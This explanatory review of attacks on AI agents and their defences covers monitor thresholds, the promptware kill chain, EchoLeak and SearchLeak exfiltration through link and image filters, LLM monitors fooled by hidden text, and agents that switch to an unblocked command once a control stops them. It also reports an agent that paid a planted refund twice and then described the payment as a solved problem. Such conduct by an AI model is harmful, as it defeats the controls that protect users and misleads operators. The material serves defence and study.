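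D is the damage that an undetected attack causes, m is the chance that the monitor misses the attack, C is the cost of investigating a false alarm, and F(m) is the number of false alarms at the setting that gives m. The table compares three settings of an imaginary monitor, assuming that each false alarm costs $20 to investigate and that one attack occurs in the period. The last three columns show the total cost for three values of D.

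| Setting | Chance of a miss | False alarms | $50,000 damage | $1 million damage | $10 million damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5% | 10,000 | $202,500 | $250,000 | **$700,000** |
| Medium | 10% | 1,000 | $25,000 | **$120,000** | $1,020,000 |
| Lax | 30% | 100 | **$17,000** | $302,000 | $3,002,000 |

Each setting is the cheapest for one amount of damage. A defender who would lose little from an attack does best with a setting that misses almost a third of attacks, so a missed attack doesn't necessarily mean the defender made a mistake.

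The paper is mainly about a defender with many systems and an attacker who knows every detection threshold and picks targets accordingly. The attacker goes undetected only if the monitor on every targeted system misses the attack, so the probability of escaping detection is the product of the monitors' miss rates. If each system is worth the same to the attacker and monitors miss 80% of attacks, the attacker's expected gain is highest when targeting four or five systems, compared with one or two if monitors miss 50%. Better detection therefore leads a sensible attacker to target fewer systems, even when no alarm ever goes off.

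Laszka and colleagues also prove that, when the thresholds are optimal, every system is a target in at least one of the attacker's best attacks. If a system were in none of them, the defender could relax its monitor slightly and get fewer false alarms without giving the attacker a better attack. Setting each threshold separately misses these opportunities, and in the paper's numerical tests, the defender's losses were lower when the thresholds were chosen together.

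In the model, the defender stops every attack that sets off an alarm. Suppose the response arrives in time only with probability r. The expected damage is then D × (1 − r(1 − m)), because a late response prevents no damage. For the system with $10 million at stake, the sensitive setting is the cheapest if every response arrives in time. If only one in ten does, the sensitive setting costs $9.25 million and the medium one $9.12 million. A defender who responds slowly has less reason to pay for a sensitive monitor, and would do better to spend the money on responding faster.

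### An attacker who keeps going after detection

In *ZERO-APT*, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how much a detection helps the defender when the attacker loses only one move. They built an attacker from language models and gave it an ordinary user's access to a Windows server. It had to reach one of five goals, such as stealing credentials or moving to a second machine. In each round of the game, the attacker acted, a defender (another language model) read the server's logs, and a third model scored the defender's evidence from 0 to 100. If the score was 75 or more, the attacker lost the results of that round and could not use the blocked actions again. Otherwise it kept what it had gained. Each game had a limit of 8 to 12 rounds.

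The defender had three levels. At the weakest, it looked for the attack in logs full of normal activity. At the middle level the logs contained only the attacker's activity, and the defender also had four detection rules. At the strongest it received a description of the attacker's techniques and a record of earlier detections as well. The attacker played 100 games at each level:

| Defender | Rounds with a correct detection | Attacker reached its goal |
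|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 3.3% | 94% |
| Middle | 31.4% | 77% |
| Strongest | 49.1% | 52% |

The strongest defender detected the attacker in about half of all rounds, but the attacker still won about half of the games. After a detection, the attacker read the judge's explanation and tried a different method. In one game, the defender caught the attacker changing a registry setting so that its program would start automatically. In the next round, the attacker used a scheduled task to do the same thing, and the defender missed it.

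Zheng and Zhu also tested Aurora, a system that writes its whole attack script in advance and can't adapt. It did far worse than attackers that could adapt, winning 84 games out of 100 against the weakest defender, 20 against the middle one and none against the strongest. Detection explains part of the gap, because the middle defender caught Aurora in about 72% of rounds. But Aurora also had no backup plan, so one detection usually ended its attack.

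Longer attacks gave the defender more opportunities, consistent with the kill chain argument, though the evidence is weaker than for the headline results. Against the strongest defender, the attacker succeeded in 14 of 20 games when the task was a short credential theft and in 11 of 20 when it was a four-stage data theft. With so few games, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The effect is clearer in the scenario where the researchers had blocked the obvious route from the start. The attacker needed four to six rounds to find a way around, compared with two or three in other scenarios, so even a barrier that an attacker can get around gives the monitors more time. Nearly all of the weakest defender's correct detections came from these games, and the attacker won only 6 of 20 against the strongest defender.

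The logs at the two stronger defender levels contained no innocent activity, which made the defender's job easier because the base-rate problem hardly arose. The weakest defender had to deal with innocent activity, and it raised a false alarm in 48% of rounds. But it also lacked the detection rules, so the results don't show how a good monitor would do on a busy network.

In other respects the experiment favours the attacker. Zheng and Zhu's attacker received an explanation of how the defender noticed, which a real intruder wouldn't get. Their defender only cancelled the detected move, while a real one could also disconnect the server or disable the stolen account. If the first correct detection had ended the game, and detections in different rounds were independent, an attacker who needed four rounds would have beaten the strongest defender about 7% of the time instead of 52%.

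## How many steps does an attack on an agent take?

The calculations so far gave the defender up to seven chances to notice an intruder, because someone who breaks into a company's network usually has to work from machine to machine. An agent can spare the attacker most of that work because it already has access to the user's mailbox and files, and it may be able to send what it finds to anyone. Chain arguments help the defender only if an attack on an agent still takes several steps and the defender can see or block them.

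### The promptware kill chain

Schneier and colleagues argue that these attacks have become long. They use the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malicious software, and they divide an attack into seven stages, modelled on the kill chain for computer intrusions:

1. **Initial access.** The attacker's text gets into the material that the model reads (prompt injection).
2. **Privilege escalation.** The text gets the model to do something that its training or its developer's instructions forbid (jailbreaking).
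3. **Reconnaissance.** The model looks for files, tools and other agents within its reach.
4. **Persistence.** The text survives beyond one session, either in the agent's memory or in a stored document that the agent will read again.
5. **Command and control.** The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
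7. **Actions on objective.** The agent steals data, spends money, runs the attacker's code or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

In Lockheed Martin's version of the kill chain, attackers do reconnaissance before they get in, but here the agent does it for them afterward.

The team coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and reported that "at least twenty-one" crossed four or more stages. Their table lists 22, of which 13 crossed four stages and nine crossed five. None crossed six. None of the three cases from 2023 crossed at least four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then.

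These figures don't show how many steps a typical attack takes, because Schneier and colleagues chose the cases for their prominence. Twelve of the 36 cases come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who publishes flaws in AI products. An attack that spreads by itself also gets more attention than a plain theft, which could explain part of the trend.

A larger collection has a similar limitation. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used language models to design attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and confirmed 479 that worked. About 13% took two steps, 50% took three and 38% took four or more. But the paper excluded one-step attacks and required the model that designed the attacks to propose a path with several steps.

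Both collections do show that long attacks are possible. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, an agent processing refunds for a shop read a planted note claiming that an earlier refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, the amount and the payee against genuine records, found that they matched, and paid $3,612.59 a second time. It then reported the payment as a problem it had solved.

### Stages that give the defender no extra chance

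The number of promptware stages is a poor estimate of k, the number of separate opportunities to notice the attacker, because injection and jailbreak often arrive in the same piece of text. A classifier that reads the text once and fails to flag it has missed both stages.

Whether a defender can detect persistence depends on where the detector is placed and how capable it is. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested planted instructions that agents carry from one session to the next. The instructions never passed through filters on the user's input because they reached the agent through document retrieval. Small detectors at the point of retrieval received the instructions but didn't flag them, while three frontier models did. Schneier and colleagues' review of defences lists none for reconnaissance.

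Some stages are also optional for the attacker. A thief who wants one file doesn't need persistence, command and control or lateral movement. Attackers add these stages to keep stealing, to send new instructions later or to reach more victims. A worm that spreads between mailboxes takes the first victim's data whether or not it reaches a second. The rise in stage counts since 2023 may therefore reflect more ambitious attacks on more capable agents, and it isn't evidence that defenders have added more obstacles.

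The coding also makes some attacks look longer than they are. In nine of the 22 long cases, "persistence" means that the planted text sat in a mailbox, document or similar store until the agent retrieved it, which is true of any email that an agent reads later. Without that stage, five of the nine drop to three stages, which leaves 17 long attacks, slightly less than half of the total. Other researchers divide attacks differently. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), for example, divides them into six stages.

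It is more useful to count the actions at which a defender could have blocked the attack. Liu and colleagues did this by marking every message or tool call that had an outside or lasting effect and moved the attack forward. They found 1,140 such actions in 479 attacks, or about 2.4 per attack.

### From a planted message to stolen data

An attack graph is a better basis for counting than a list of stages, because it contains only what the attacker needs. Consider an email assistant that reads a user's messages, searches the user's files and sends mail. An attacker outside the company wants a confidential document and can do nothing except send the user an email. To get the document, the attacker needs all of the following:

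1. The mail system delivers the message.
2. The assistant reads it, usually because the user has asked for something that brings it up.
3. The classifier that looks for prompt injections lets it through.
4. The model follows the text as an instruction.
5. The assistant has access to the document and finds it.
6. The data have a way out.
7. Nothing blocks the data as they leave.

The attack needs all seven conditions to hold, so the graph as a whole is an "and" node. But the sixth condition is an "or" node, because the data may be able to leave by several routes. The assistant could email the document to the attacker. It could also show the user a link with the data hidden in the address, or an image that the user's browser loads from such an address without a click. Microsoft (2025) lists these routes among the known ways of stealing data through a language model. To stop the attack at this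 point, a defender has to close every available route.

Seven conditions give the defender many places to block the attack but few chances to notice it. An outside observer sees only two events, the assistant reading an email and then sending one, perhaps seconds later. If the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each event, the attacker stays undetected 64% of the time, compared with 21% for an attack with seven visible steps.

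Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, measured how hard it is to meet such conditions together. They built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to attack it. The contestants had to make it send a particular message to a particular address. These are the results for the first phase:

| Condition | Emails that met it | Share of those that met the previous condition |
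|---|---|---|
| Contestant submitted the email | 371,000 | – |
| Assistant retrieved it | 362,000 | 98% |
| No defence detected it | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant used its tool for sending mail | 7,200 | 4% |
| Message had the right address | 6,100 | 85% |
| Message had the right content | 3,000 | 49% |

Fewer than 1% of the emails met every condition, but contestants could send as many as they liked. The assistant also ran on two fairly weak models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini.

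The conditions were not independent. The assistant used its mail tool for 19% of the emails that a defence detected, but for only 4% of those that escaped detection. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off, because text that the model readily obeys is also easier to recognise as an attack. About 24,400 emails made the assistant send exactly the right message, and about half of all emails escaped detection. If the two had been unrelated, about 12,000 emails would have met every condition, four times the actual number.

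Some of that gap may also come from levels of the contest where the only defence was to mark outside text so that the model would treat it as data. Those levels had no detector, so every email sent there counts as undetected, and the marking made the model less likely to obey the emails.

### EchoLeak

The best-known real case had an additional obstacle, because the assistant couldn't send mail. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email from outside could make it leak that material. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists four protections that they got past:

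- **A classifier for prompt injections.** It missed the email because the text never mentioned AI and read like instructions to the human recipient.
- **A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers.** It recognised the usual way of writing a link but not some less common ones.
- **A browser rule that allowed images only from approved addresses.** One of the approved Microsoft services would fetch content from any other address on request, so it could pass the data on.
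- **Copilot's references to its sources.** These could have drawn the user's attention to the strange email, but the email contained a request not to mention it.

The first three could have stopped the theft, while the fourth could only have revealed it afterwards. Once all four were bypassed, the user only had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. The data was stolen as the answer appeared on the screen.

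All four failed partly because the researchers could work on them one at a time. The first version of their attack needed the user to click a link, as did a February 2024 attack on the same product described in Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024). Replacing the link with an image made the click unnecessary, but the browser blocked the image. The next version avoided the block but needed the user to accept an invitation to a website. The final version worked without a click or an accepted invitation.

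Multiplying an attacker's chances of getting past each barrier can be misleading, because a gap in a fixed rule works every time once somebody has found it. A 10% chance at each of three barriers may describe the search for such gaps, but the finished attack gets past all three nearly every time. In EchoLeak, chance still affected whether Copilot retrieved the email, and the researchers improved their odds by making the email relevant to many topics.

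EchoLeak's stages also don't match its obstacles one to one. Schneier and colleagues count four stages, but two of the four protections, the link filter and the browser rule, guarded only the last stage. They classify Copilot's automatic mixing of outside and internal material as privilege escalation. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define the terms more narrowly and treat retrieval as part of how an injection reaches the model, not as a jailbreak.

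Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it, and confirmed that no customers had been affected. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which is based on public information, Copilot now removes from outside content the kinds of embedded images and links that the attack used. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers ways to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

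In a general account of its defences two months later, Microsoft wrote that it expects some injections to succeed, uses fixed rules to block known ways for data to leave, and looks for variants of each flaw that researchers report. Yet in June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. This attack started with a click on a link instead of an email, but again an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing, fetched an address that contained the stolen data. One of the protections neutralised the image that carried the data, but only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser had already requested the image by then, so even an automatic defence can be too slow.

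According to Varonis, the attack needed all three of the weaknesses it exploited, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. The two attacks got in differently, but both sent data out through the same kind of service, one on Microsoft's approved list that fetches outside addresses. Microsoft could have blocked both attacks by removing every such service from the list.

### How permissions shorten the chain

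Much of the work behind EchoLeak went into finding a way to send data out, which an agent that can open web pages already has. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail account. One email with hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox and then open the attacker's web address with the data added to it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers might not have seen it.

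In ShadowLeak, the agent read the attacker's text once and then took only actions it was allowed to take. Schneier and colleagues acknowledge that injection alone may be enough if the attacker asks for something the model would normally do. Searching an inbox and opening a web page are ordinary tasks, so the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. For the email assistant, having a way to send data out makes the most visible difference. The table covers the case where the model has already followed the planted message and found the document.

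| What the assistant may do | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|
| Read mail and files, and answer the user | A flaw that lets data out with the answer |
| Also draft emails | The user to send the draft |
| Also send emails within the company | A colleague or another agent to pass the data on |
| Also send emails to anyone | Nothing, unless a filter stops the message |

Each new permission gives the attacker an easier way to get data out, and the earlier ways still work. In the last row, the only difficult step is getting the model to follow the attacker's instructions.

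The number of steps in an attack therefore depends on how far the attacker's goal is from what the agent is already allowed to do. An attacker who only wants to mislead the user may need few steps even when the agent's permissions are narrow. The false answer is itself the harm, so the attacker doesn't need a way to send data out. In one of Schneier and colleagues' two-stage cases, hidden text on a web page changed what ChatGPT's search tool told its users. An attacker who wants to control an agent for months needs many more steps, however broad the agent's permissions are.

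An attack takes the fewest steps when a jailbreaker only wants forbidden text, because the jailbreaker doesn't have to plant a message or find a way to get data out. If one answer contains everything the jailbreaker wants, the number of steps, k, is 1, and a defender with a 20% chance of noticing each step misses the attack 80% of the time. The same defender has twenty chances to notice a project that takes twenty answers.

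## What does layered monitoring change for an agent?

An attack on an agent may have only two or three visible steps, but the operator can watch those steps from several places.

### Five places to watch

Consider again the email assistant, which an outsider's planted message causes to find a confidential document and send it out. The operator can watch for this at five points:

| What the monitor reads | What it can catch | Before or after the harm | Main cost |
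|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | The planted message | Before | Loss of harmless text |
| Proposed tool calls | The search for the document and the attempt to send it | Before, if each call waits for the check | Delays and wrongly blocked actions |
| Outgoing data | The document on its way out | Before, if nothing leaves until the check ends | A check on every exit |
| The whole session | An outside email, then a file search, then a message to a stranger | Either, depending on when the monitor runs | Keeping and reading long private records |
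| All sessions together | The same planted message in many mailboxes | After the first thefts, before later ones | Long-term logs and a record of normal use |

Extra monitors help less than you would expect from their number. If each of the five has an independent 20% chance of catching the theft, all five miss it 33% of the time (0.8^5). But if the operator reviews sessions only afterwards, the last two monitors come too late to save this document, and the thief gets it 51% of the time (0.8^3). The monitors are also unlikely to be independent, because several read the same text.

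A filter on incoming content acts earliest, but it can remove text that the assistant needs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents doing simulated banking, Slack and travel tasks. Its automated attacker revised its planted text based on which versions had worked. Two of the filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

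Filters also did worse when users left the decisions to the agent. With PIGuard protecting an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, 22 of 127 attacks succeeded when the user had spelled out the whole task, and 13 of 24 succeeded when the user had asked for something like doing everything on a to-do list. The attacker's text can pass for an ordinary item on such a list, which leaves little for a filter that looks for suspicious instructions to detect. Asking an assistant to deal with overnight emails is the same kind of request.

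A monitor that compares each proposed tool call with the user's request could catch an assistant that starts looking for bank statements when the user wanted a summary of the news. The monitor does badly when the attacker leaves the task alone and gives the agent false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies planted text that a model mistakes for trusted information, such as a record that a message came from a colleague. The agent still does what the user asked, but with the attacker's data. A checker that compared the agent's actions with the user's request let 94 of 108 such attacks through, and a filter on incoming text detected none of them.

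A monitor on outgoing data can catch a leak without detecting how the attacker fooled the model, because it can react to a confidential document or an unfamiliar recipient. But links and images in an answer can carry data too, so the operator has to check those as well as sent mail. The check also has to finish before the data leaves, which it failed to do in the SearchLeak attack on Copilot.

Reading an outside email, searching files and sending a message are all normal for an assistant, so a monitor that checks each action separately may pass all three. A session monitor can react to the combination. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that agents differ from plain language models partly because a series of individually permitted actions can cause harm. In the email theft, the monitor has to run just before the assistant sends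 the document, because the series isn't complete until then and sending it causes the loss.

Batch-level monitoring looks for patterns across many sessions or accounts. Suppose an attacker sends the same planted email to 1,000 users, and the other monitors flag it in 2% of sessions. On average, the first alarm comes in the 50th session. By then 49 users may have lost data, but the operator can still delete the email from the other 950 mailboxes. Batch-level monitoring wouldn't help if the attacker emailed only one executive, because there would be no pattern across sessions to detect.

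Monitoring all sessions together can also expose an attack that plants text in the agent's memory for later use. Chu points out that saving the text looks like a normal write, and using it weeks later looks like a normal read. Because these steps happen in different sessions, checking each session separately can't connect them.

### Where 1,000 attacks stopped

An attack success rate gives the share of attacks that got through, but not what stopped the others. To find out, Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded everything that passed between agents and their models. The attacker was another agent with a valid login that sent requests through A2A, a standard protocol for communication between agents. It tried to get the target to install a program that would take orders from the attacker and hand over decoy files.

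Han paired three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with five Chinese models and ran three versions of the attack 20 times on each of the 15 combinations, for 900 cases. Another 100 cases tested the effect of labels. A language model sorted the 900 outcomes twice, and a person settled the 94 cases in which the two rounds differed or the model could not decide.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
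|---|---|---|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model went along, but the agent program's controls blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attacker got the files | 243 | 27.0% |

Han designed the attack to produce a spread of outcomes instead of the highest possible success rate, so 27% is not an estimate of the risk in practice. The results for each layer are more informative. In 325 cases the model went along with the whole attack, and the agent program's controls, such as lists of permitted commands, stopped only 82 of those, about a quarter. One reason is that the model often tried another method after a control blocked it. For example, when Hermes stopped a tool from writing to a protected location, the model wrote there through the command line.

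The controls could still decide whether an attack succeeded. In one version of the attack, the model Kimi K2.7 Code never refused outright when it ran in OpenClaw, but OpenClaw's controls kept the attacker from getting anything in 20 tries. When the same model faced the same attack in Claude Code, the attacker got the files every time.

Across all models, the attacker got the files in 12% of cases against Hermes, 24% against OpenClaw and 45% against Claude Code. Han traced part of this difference to a label. Hermes tells the model that a message from another agent is untrusted, and that it should not follow instructions in the message or disclose secrets. OpenClaw only notes where the message came from, and Claude Code, which has no built-in support for the protocol, adds nothing. Han then varied the labels in Hermes, with 20 runs for each condition:

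- **Messages from other agents.** Replacing the warning with a neutral note raised the attacker's success rate from 0% to 60%.
- **Tools.** With a malicious tool already installed, adding a warning to the tool's description cut the success rate from 95% to 0%.
- **Memory.** Planting a memory of an earlier successful attack raised the success rate from 0% to 35%, and a warning label brought it back to 0%.

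These are large effects for a sentence or two of text. But Han chose the combination of attack and model where Hermes differed most from the other two programs. The neutral note also left out the orders about embedded instructions and secrets, so the first test can't separate the effect of those orders from the effect of calling the message untrusted. All 1,000 cases were attacks, so they don't show how often a warning would make an agent refuse legitimate work.

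Han's attacker also followed a fixed procedure, whereas a real one could rewrite its messages to get around a label. In Ma and colleagues' tests, where the attacker could adapt, marking outside text as untrusted lowered the attacker's success rate against GPT-4o-mini only from 52% to about 47%. A label takes almost no effort to add, but it works only if the model follows it.

### Does the attacker have to cross every layer?

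Han argues that the asymmetry favours the defender. The attacker has to get text into the agent, get the model to follow it and get the resulting action past the program's controls, while the defender can stop the attack at any of these layers. This is the kill chain argument with layers of defence in place of stages of attack.

The argument holds for one attempt along one route. Within a layer, the attacker often has several options and needs only one to work. For example, text can enter through a message, a tool description or the agent's memory, and Hermes originally labelled only the messages. The attacker may also be able to replace a blocked action with an equivalent one that isn't blocked. In an attack graph, the layers together form an "and" node, because the attacker must get past all of them, but some of the layers are themselves "or" nodes.

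If each of the three layers independently stops 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get through all three. But if the attacker finds a channel without a label and an action without a block, only the model is left, and 20% get through. Han's results suggest that finding such gaps isn't hard, since only one of the 15 combinations withstood all three versions of the attack.

Three layers also don't necessarily give the defender three separate chances to respond. Han's attack depends entirely on whether the agent installs the program. After that, the attacker sends commands to the program and receives the files from it directly, so monitors on the agent have nothing more to read. Han acknowledges that the target has only one chance to defend itself.

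Chu describes similar layers but reaches a less reassuring conclusion. A control that reads only one layer can't detect an attack confined to another, so a sensible attacker will choose a layer that has no control. To find the gaps, Chu sorted 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026 into a grid of seven layers and four classes of delay between planting an attack and the harm. The layers include the model, its memory, its tools and its cooperation with other agents.

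Seven of the grid's 28 cells had no published defence. Chu counts documented attacks in three of them:

- attacks through tools in which the harm builds up gradually or waits for a trigger
- attacks of the same slow kind on cooperation between agents
- attacks through outside components, such as software packages, that do their harm in a later session

The survey also describes research on hidden backdoors in models, which belongs in another of the undefended cells, so the count of three looks too low.

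The seven are cells in a grid, not types of attack, so a different grid would give a different number. Chu also did the sorting alone, and the search left out most industry reports, so companies may have defences that they haven't published. Perhaps more worrying, none of the ten security benchmarks in the survey covers attacks that span several sessions, so an operator can't use them to test whether batch-level monitoring would catch one.

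### Removing the path instead

A monitor tries to catch a dangerous action but leaves it possible. An operator can instead make the action impossible, which works even if nobody notices the attack. The simplest method is least privilege, or giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an assistant that summarises newsletters doesn't need the user's bank statements or a way to write to strangers.

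Meta's "rule of two" applies this idea to Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Under the rule, an agent should combine at most two of the three in one session unless a person approves. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel, who considers the rule helpful but incomplete because some attacks work with only two of the three. Fogel also said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, since the agent needed only commands already on the list.

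Software can also set permissions for each task. A system called Progent limits which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Progent cut the success rate of false-data attacks from 49% to 22%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 86.5% to 81.4%.

How much usefulness an agent loses depends on the work. On Ma and colleagues' banking, Slack and travel tasks, Progent lowered the completion rate by at most seven percentage points. On a more open-ended set of coding, shopping and everyday tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 47% without Progent and 7% with it. Permissions are easiest to write when the user knows the steps in advance, but people often want an assistant because they don't know the steps.

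### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted text but prevents that text from deciding what the agent does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) classes it as a change in how an agent is built, not in how anyone watches it. Suppose a user wants the assistant to find the new rent in the landlord's latest email and send the figure to Anna:

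1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the rent and sends it to Anna.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the rent. It can't use any tools.
3. Software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin. Rules determine what the agent may do with data from each source.

If the email also contains an order to send the user's bank statements to a stranger, the order has no effect, because the program has no such step. The attacker could still make the second model return a false rent amount. The labels and rules cover cases where false data would be dangerous, such as when the program takes the recipient's address from the email.

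In Ma and colleagues' tests on five models, no attack on CaMeL succeeded in the banking or Slack tasks, and no more than 6% succeeded in the travel tasks. But an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed only 40% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 70% without it.

Choi and colleagues tried their false-data attacks on both monitors and limits, using an agent that ran on GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
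|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Filter on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Check of actions against the user's request | 45.4% |
| Progent's permissions | 22.2% |
| CaMeL without rules on data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal rules | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict rules | 0% |

The two monitors had almost no effect on the attacks' success rate, while the limits cut it by about half or more. The comparison puts the monitors at a disadvantage, because the researchers designed these attacks to look nothing like planted instructions. When they tried 935 ordinary planted instructions, the filter detected about a third, and the agent carried out only 0.2% of the attacks even with no added defence.

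CaMeL's normal version did poorly because a bug dropped the labels when the second model extracted data. The strict version also tracks indirect influence, such as when an email's contents affect which step the program takes. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without an added defence.

Later designs are meant to keep the protection with less loss of performance. ROPE, which four of the *AutoDojo* researchers helped build, also tracks the origin of data, and it accepts a sensitive input only if the value traces back to the user. In its developers' own tests on the banking, Slack and travel tasks, ROPE lowered performance by at most seven percentage points, and about 4% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded.

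*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that work together. The planning model has to write its program before it reads any data, so the extension adds a description of the output format to every tool, which developers need to write only once per tool. A request to deal with last night's emails is harder for this design to handle, because the right steps depend on the contents of the emails.

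### When the monitor is a language model

Many monitors are language models, so text that misleads an agent may also mislead its monitor. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (July 2026) describes an attack on coding agents asked to check other people's code for security problems. Text hidden in the code could make the agents run an attacker's commands on the user's machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack worked on Claude Code and Codex in a mode where the agents approve their own commands.

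The AI Now Institute concludes that models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions, and it advises against using agents for cyber defence or critical infrastructure. Its conclusion is a good reason to give a monitor only the powers it needs. The agents in the demonstration could run commands, so an attacker who fooled them could run commands through them. If a monitor can only answer "allow" or "block", an attacker who fools it gets no further than if there were no monitor.

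Operators can also limit how much influence the untrusted text has on the verdict. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor that borrows CaMeL's division of labour, in which one role reads the text and another makes the decision. A fixed rule, such as a ban on sending files to new addresses, doesn't involve a language model. But the objection still applies to a defence made up only of language models, because text that fools one may fool the rest.

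### Approving by habit

A person could check the agent's actions. This makes the most sense for irreversible actions, such as sending a contract to a new client. Permissions can't distinguish legitimate uses of such an action from malicious ones, because the same action may be what the user wants or what an attacker wants.

People who see many approval requests start to grant them by habit. The AI Now Institute calls this "prompt fatigue", and Chu also warns that human review gets worse as the volume grows. An assistant that asks for approval 40 times a day asks 14,600 times a year, and perhaps one of those requests comes from an attacker. If it asks only before irreversible actions, say twice a day, the user sees 730 requests a year and can give each one more thought. Fewer requests are therefore likely to protect the user better, provided they cover the actions that matter.

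Even an attentive user can't make a good decision with false information. Choi and colleagues got three coding agents to accept malicious code by giving them a fake record of a review. All three asked the user for approval first, but the explanation on the screen came from the deceived model and made the code look safe. When the same researchers tested the checker that compared actions with requests, it referred 14 attacks to a human reviewer and gave the wrong reason for 13 of them.

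A request for approval is more reliable if ordinary software fills in the facts, such as the recipient's address and the name of the attached file. That would help the user of an email assistant spot a stranger's address. It would help the users of the coding agents less, because they would have had to read the code themselves, a job they had given to the agent.

### After the data has gone

Reviews of whole sessions often detect a theft only after it has happened, and they can't retrieve a document that the attacker already has. Staff can't act fast enough to stop a message that leaves within seconds, so monitoring and containment have to work at the agents' speed, as Fogel recommends.

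The operator can also slow the attack down. If the mail system holds every message to a new recipient for ten minutes, a monitor that needs two minutes to read the session can still stop the theft. The hold also delays legitimate messages to new recipients, and it does not stop data from leaving through a link or an image.

Discovering an attack late still has some value, because the operator can remove the planted email from other mailboxes, replace any passwords in the stolen document and close the route that the data took. These steps protect other users, but they do little for a victim whose only valuable secret has already been stolen.

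## How much does repeated trying help the attacker?

Filters, permissions and delays may stop one planted message, but the attacker can send another. If each attempt independently has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so enough attempts make success almost certain, however small p is. Some test results now cover both single and repeated attempts. In most of them, repetition helped the attacker much less than the formula predicts, while a better-trained attacker often needed only one attempt.

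### From one attempt to 200

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a document that describes how a developer tested a model. VentureBeat reported its results for repeated prompt injection. In a test where the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a coding test, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards.

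Anthropic has released several models since Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks from a contest, across 28 scenarios, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The success rate was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and between 20.0% and 43.9% against the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

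Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) uses a larger set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an upgrade that followed in November.

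The last column of this table shows what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt:

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | Predicted for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (July) | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 (July) | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 (September) | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

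The prediction is too high in every row, but rounding accounts for the gap for Fable 5.1. Five of 7,124 runs succeeded, or 0.07%, and the formula gives 1.0% from that rate. When successes are this rare, 15 attempts are too few to test whether attempts are independent.

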